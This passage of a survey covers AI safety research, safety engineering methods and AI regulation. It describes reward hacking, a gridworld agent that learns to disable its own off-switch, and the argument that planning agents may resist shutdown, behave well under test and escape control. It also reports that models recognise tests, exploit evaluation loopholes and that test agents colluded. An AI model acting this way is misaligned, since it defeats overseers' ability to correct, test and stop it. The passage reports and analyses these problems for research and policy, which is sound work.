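AI safety researchers mostly used small RL agents to study problems they expected from more powerful ones. Safety engineers assess whether a particular machine is safe where people will use it. Lawmakers regulate planning, RL and predictive systems mainly by the type of product or decision, although the European Union now also has separate rules for general-purpose models.

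### RL agents as a model for AI safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way through the room.
- **Reward hacking:** It earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
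- **Scalable oversight:** People cannot check every object it throws away.
- **Safe exploration:** It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distribution shift:** Habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Simple fixes can create new problems. If designers penalise the robot for every difference from the room's original state, it will also resist changes that people make. They could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box.

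Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to become more pressing as RL spread. They thought that systems that only make recommendations could usually do little harm, while machines that control industrial processes could do harm that people might not be able to correct. The Dutch benefits case complicates this view, because a model that only ranked applications helped expose families to ruinous demands for repayment.

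A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned eight safety problems into small games on a grid. Nearly all are ordinary Markov decision processes. Each game gives the agent a reward and has a hidden performance score that reflects what the designers want. In one game, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. Its direct path crosses a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the game ends after 100 steps. A button off that path disables the interruption.

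Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the route via the button takes 12. The direct route earns 43 points if nothing interrupts the agent and −100 if something does, an average of −28.5. The button route always earns 38, so an agent that maximises reward learns to disable its own off-switch. The hidden score counts only games without an interruption, so the direct route scores higher on it, 43 points to 38.

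Two standard RL programs learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in games like this one. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither program could find out what the reward left out. They chose the problems with very powerful future agents in mind, and the grids were a minimal check. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also became a test for more practical work. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it beside Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach a target without entering unsafe areas.

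### The shift to language models

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers found by November 2023. Safe RL was one of four main clusters of terms, and the largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. Language models were not yet dominant. The review left out papers that applied to only one field, which would exclude much of the work on aircraft and medicine.

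Much of the field has since shifted to language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that papers about them overtook RL papers at major AI conferences during 2024. The number of RL papers kept growing, but some of that growth probably comes from using RL to train language models.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work internally, attacks that reveal their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended.

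These figures exaggerate the decline of research on narrow systems, much of which continued under other names. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems as safety research and put work on the robustness of narrow models in another category. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study had called safety research, their method put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning, including some work on cautious forms of RL.

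*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which covers 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics up to July 2025, also found that safety researchers still pay much attention to how RL agents explore and how robust they are. Problems such as the lack of a way to appeal an automated decision appear almost only in the ethics papers, and unsafe exploration almost only in the safety papers. About 95% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. A researcher who studies COMPAS and one who studies CoinRun may therefore never read each other's work, though both study what happens when designers train a system on the wrong signal.

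Official reports have narrowed their scope too. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers only risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI's capabilities. The 2025 edition also discussed bias and privacy. The 2026 report defines general-purpose AI broadly enough to include AlphaFold 3, because people can adapt it to several tasks in biology. Marcus had used AlphaFold as an example of a specialised system.

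### Would many bounded systems be safer?

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services. Each would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and none would need long-term goals of its own. One might design a part, while another tests the design and a third looks for faults.

The December 2025 drives on Mars fit this proposal quite well. The language model had broad knowledge, but its task was limited to suggesting routes for others to check.

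One objection is that customers may prefer a single agent that does the whole job, since dividing work into services takes effort and loses information. Bounds can also fail. OpenAI intended to keep the agents in its hacking test apart, but they found a way to work together.

Bounded systems could also cause large-scale harm without long-term goals. A government could use narrow surveillance tools to stay in power with the support of fewer people. A company could train a model only to persuade, a task that offers plenty of data and quick feedback. Essential services could come to depend on one system, so that a single fault would stop them all. That last risk may be the easiest to manage because operators can see it coming, although foresight does not always prevent failure. Regulators already knew that trading was automated before the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged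 and largely recovered in about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to each other. These scenarios are speculative, and most of them depend on what people choose to do with the systems.

### The argument against long-term planning agents

Michael Cohen and colleagues argue in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) that some agents may be impossible to test safely. They are concerned with agents that RL has trained to plan over long periods far better than people can. The argument has three steps:

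1. An agent that maximises reward over a long period gains from making sure the reward keeps coming, which may include stopping people from switching it off.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it had a real chance to escape control.
3. A test that gives the agent a real chance is dangerous, and a test that doesn't give it one reveals little about what the agent would do if it had one.

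They conclude that governments should not allow developers to build such agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) endorses this conclusion.

The button in the gridworld is a small example of the first step. Evidence from language models has added support for the second. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that they find loopholes in evaluations.

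In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner objects to the first step, arguing that reward changes an agent during training but the trained agent need not pursue reward itself. The CoinRun results support him, since the agents ran to the right even when doing so brought no reward. But if Turner is right, an agent's goal is harder to predict, and an agent with some other long-term goal could also gain from avoiding shutdown.

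The third step is disputable because developers don't have to rely on one final test. They can study weaker agents first, examine a model's internal workings, and limit what it can do once deployed. The main dispute is whether evidence from weaker agents applies to stronger ones. A ban would also need a clear boundary, which is hard to draw because an agent trained on short tasks may still be able to plan over longer periods.

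The argument has little relevance to most narrow RL systems. BCOOLER predicted energy use 15 minutes ahead and had no information about the people supervising it. KataGo plans many moves ahead, but only in the game of Go.

### Hazard analysis and the safety case

Safety engineers usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Fearnley and Habli explain in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that "harm" here traditionally means damage to human health, property or the environment. Industry standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for cars, build on this definition. AI researchers have widened the word to cover social injustice and human extinction. Under the older definition, the injustice of wrongly jailing a defendant would not count as a safety failure.

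Engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and work out what could cause it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe three common methods, which can all be applied to overheating in a server room:

- **A hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** explores departures from normal operation. What if the flow of cooling water is too low, or starts too late?
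- **A fault tree** works down from the hazard to its causes. The room overheats if the controller provides too little cooling and the backup also fails to take over.
- **A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** works up from each component. If a temperature sensor reads 2°F too low, what will the controller do, and will the backup notice?

The controller and the backup may use the same sensor. A fault in that sensor would then disable both, although the fault tree seems to require two separate faults.

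The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the server room, developers could argue, without proving anything about the learned policy, that an independent thermostat will restore conventional control before the temperature becomes dangerous. The evidence would be tests of the thermostat and measurements of how fast the room heats up.

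Because a safety case depends on its setting, McDermid and colleagues call this approach "downstream" safety. The same humanoid robot needs a limit on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, and a reliable way to switch it off in a factory, where maintenance staff are most at risk. Developers of language models work "upstream", testing for dangerous capabilities before anyone knows all the models' uses. Some now write safety cases too, arguing, for example, that a model cannot cause a catastrophe or that their controls would prevent one.

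### What the standards ask of learned components

Traditional safety methods look for parts that fail, but a learned component can cause an accident while every part works as intended, as Uber's software did in Tempe. *ISO 21448* (2022), a standard for cars, covers such accidents. Developers following it sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then reduce the risk in the known hazardous ones and search for unknown ones. Uber already knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks, so applying this method should have caught the fault in how its software handled them.

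*UL 4600*, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists many topics the case must cover, including training data, but sets no driving test or pass mark. After launch, the developer must track indicators that could reveal a false assumption. For example, if the case assumes that the software rarely changes an object's label, the developer should count how often it does. The standard's flexibility suits a new technology, but the result of an assessment depends heavily on how critical the assessor is.

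*ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI components by their influence on safety. They range from components that carry out a safety function themselves, such as stopping a machine, to components that engineers have separated from the safety function so that they cannot affect it. The report also classifies the technology by whether existing methods can verify it, extra methods could, or no known method is enough. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. A planned successor, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, is meant to add them.

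The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 on what it calls learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, test on separate data, and confirm that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's hardware. The model may not keep learning in service. The guidance covers supervised learning, the kind used for predictive systems, but leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition.

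### Why a target failure rate is hard to demonstrate

Suppose a robot arm must stop whenever a person enters its work area, and may miss at most one entry in 10,000. A conventional design could use two door switches. If each fails once in 1,000 openings and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million openings. Engineers know the failure rate of one switch from long experience with the same part.

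Now suppose a camera and a neural network replace the switches. The network recognises everyone except people in reflective clothing, whom it always misses. In the factory where the developers test it, such a person makes one entry in 100,000. By the same formula as for driverless cars, 30,000 entries without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the target is met. The probability of passing is

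$$e^{-30{,}000/100{,}000} = e^{-0.3} \approx 0.74$$

The network will probably pass, and in this factory it does meet the target. In a second factory, where people in reflective clothing make one entry in 500, the same network misses 20 times as many entries as the target allows. The test result doesn't apply there because the network's failure rate depends on who walks in.

A second camera with the same network would miss the same people. A different network might miss them too if its training data also contained little reflective clothing. Retraining could fix this fault but introduce another, so the developers would have to repeat the test.

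The stricter the safety target, the harder it is to verify by testing. Aviation rules require failures that would cause a catastrophe to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could demonstrate directly. Standards therefore call for evidence about data and development, or for a simpler device that keeps the machine safe when the neural network is wrong.

### The EU AI Act

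The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for high-risk uses and for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs independent assessment under certain EU product laws. Both rules apply whatever technique the system uses. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust.

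The rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers must document the model, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. A model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. Both sets of duties can apply, for example when a company builds a hiring tool on a language model.

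The Act treats systems like those in the earlier cases very differently:

| System | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch policy | Listed high-risk use |
| Sepsis alert | High-risk if medical device law requires independent assessment |
| Reoffending score | Listed high-risk use, or banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Model that selects benefit claims for checks | Probably a listed high-risk use |
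| Driverless car or aircraft collision avoidance | Left mainly to vehicle and aviation law |
| Data-centre cooling controller | High-risk only if it is a safety component |
| Go program | No special duties |

The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions that a particular person will commit a crime, and only if they rest solely on profiling or on personality traits. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A system like COMPAS, which scores people after an arrest, would probably count as high-risk rather than banned. Predictions about places generally fall outside the ban.

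The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. They were due in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the technical standards companies need to comply were late. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The ban on certain crime predictions has applied since February 2025, and the rules for new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act's rules for language models therefore took effect years before the high-risk duties will apply to predictive systems whose harms were already well documented.

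People still have some legal protection during the delay. The Dutch data protection authority acted against the benefits office under privacy law, long before the AI Act. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling limits the defence that a person made the final decision.

### Medical software and automated decisions in the United States

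The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. A 2016 law exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2022 guidance that software that raises sepsis alarms is still a medical device, because clinicians have too little time to check its reasoning. By then, Epic's first sepsis model had been in use for four years. The agency authorised a different sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. Its revised guidance of January 2026 gives more leeway to software that recommends a single option, but still treats urgency as a reason to regulate. A dosing policy like the AI Clinician's would have trouble qualifying for the exemption from device regulation, because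 a doctor cannot easily check why it recommends one dose over another.

Retraining can change a model after the FDA has authorised it. Developers can now submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, developers do not need a new authorisation for each change it covers.

Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must tell people beforehand that they use automated decision-making technology, explain on request how it reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

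The rules apply only if the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other information, and have the authority to change the decision. Some caseworkers in Douglas County might not have met this test, because they wrongly believed that a child welfare score included the parents' criminal records. But the rules bind only businesses, not public bodies, so they would not apply to a county's child welfare score or a court's use of COMPAS.

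### What falls between them

The law appears to leave a clear gap for RL controllers in private plants. A cooling system such as BCOOLER makes no decisions about people and is not a general-purpose model. The AI Act does list safety components of critical infrastructure, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres, but a controller that only saves energy would not normally count as one.

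Older rules still cover much of the physical danger. Employers have to protect their workers whatever software runs the machines. US rules on highly hazardous chemicals require a hazard analysis and a review of process changes, including at refrigeration plants with at least 10,000 pounds of ammonia. From January 2027, an EU regulation on machinery will require independent assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning. Engineers can also keep the learned controller separate from the safety function, a distinction used in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, though a bad controller may still force the safety function to act more often.

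The controller is therefore regulated, but the rules were written to protect workers and neighbours from recognised hazards, and they barely address a policy that changes every day. Outsiders also learn little from near misses, because the owner of a cooling plant generally has no duty to publish how often the backup took over from an AI controller. In contrast, a carmaker in the United States has to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The lack of reporting hardly matters where a failure would only raise an electricity bill, but it matters more as similar controllers spread to plants where a fault could injure people, because each operator would have to discover the same weakness separately.

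The legal gap is more serious for the drug-design software that generated toxic molecules. The software is too specialised to be a general-purpose model under the AI Act, its use is not on the Act's high-risk list, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans developing or making chemical weapons but sets no specific rules for who may obtain software that can design them. For now, control over access depends mostly on the developers. Bengio and colleagues include biological and chemical misuse among the risks they study.
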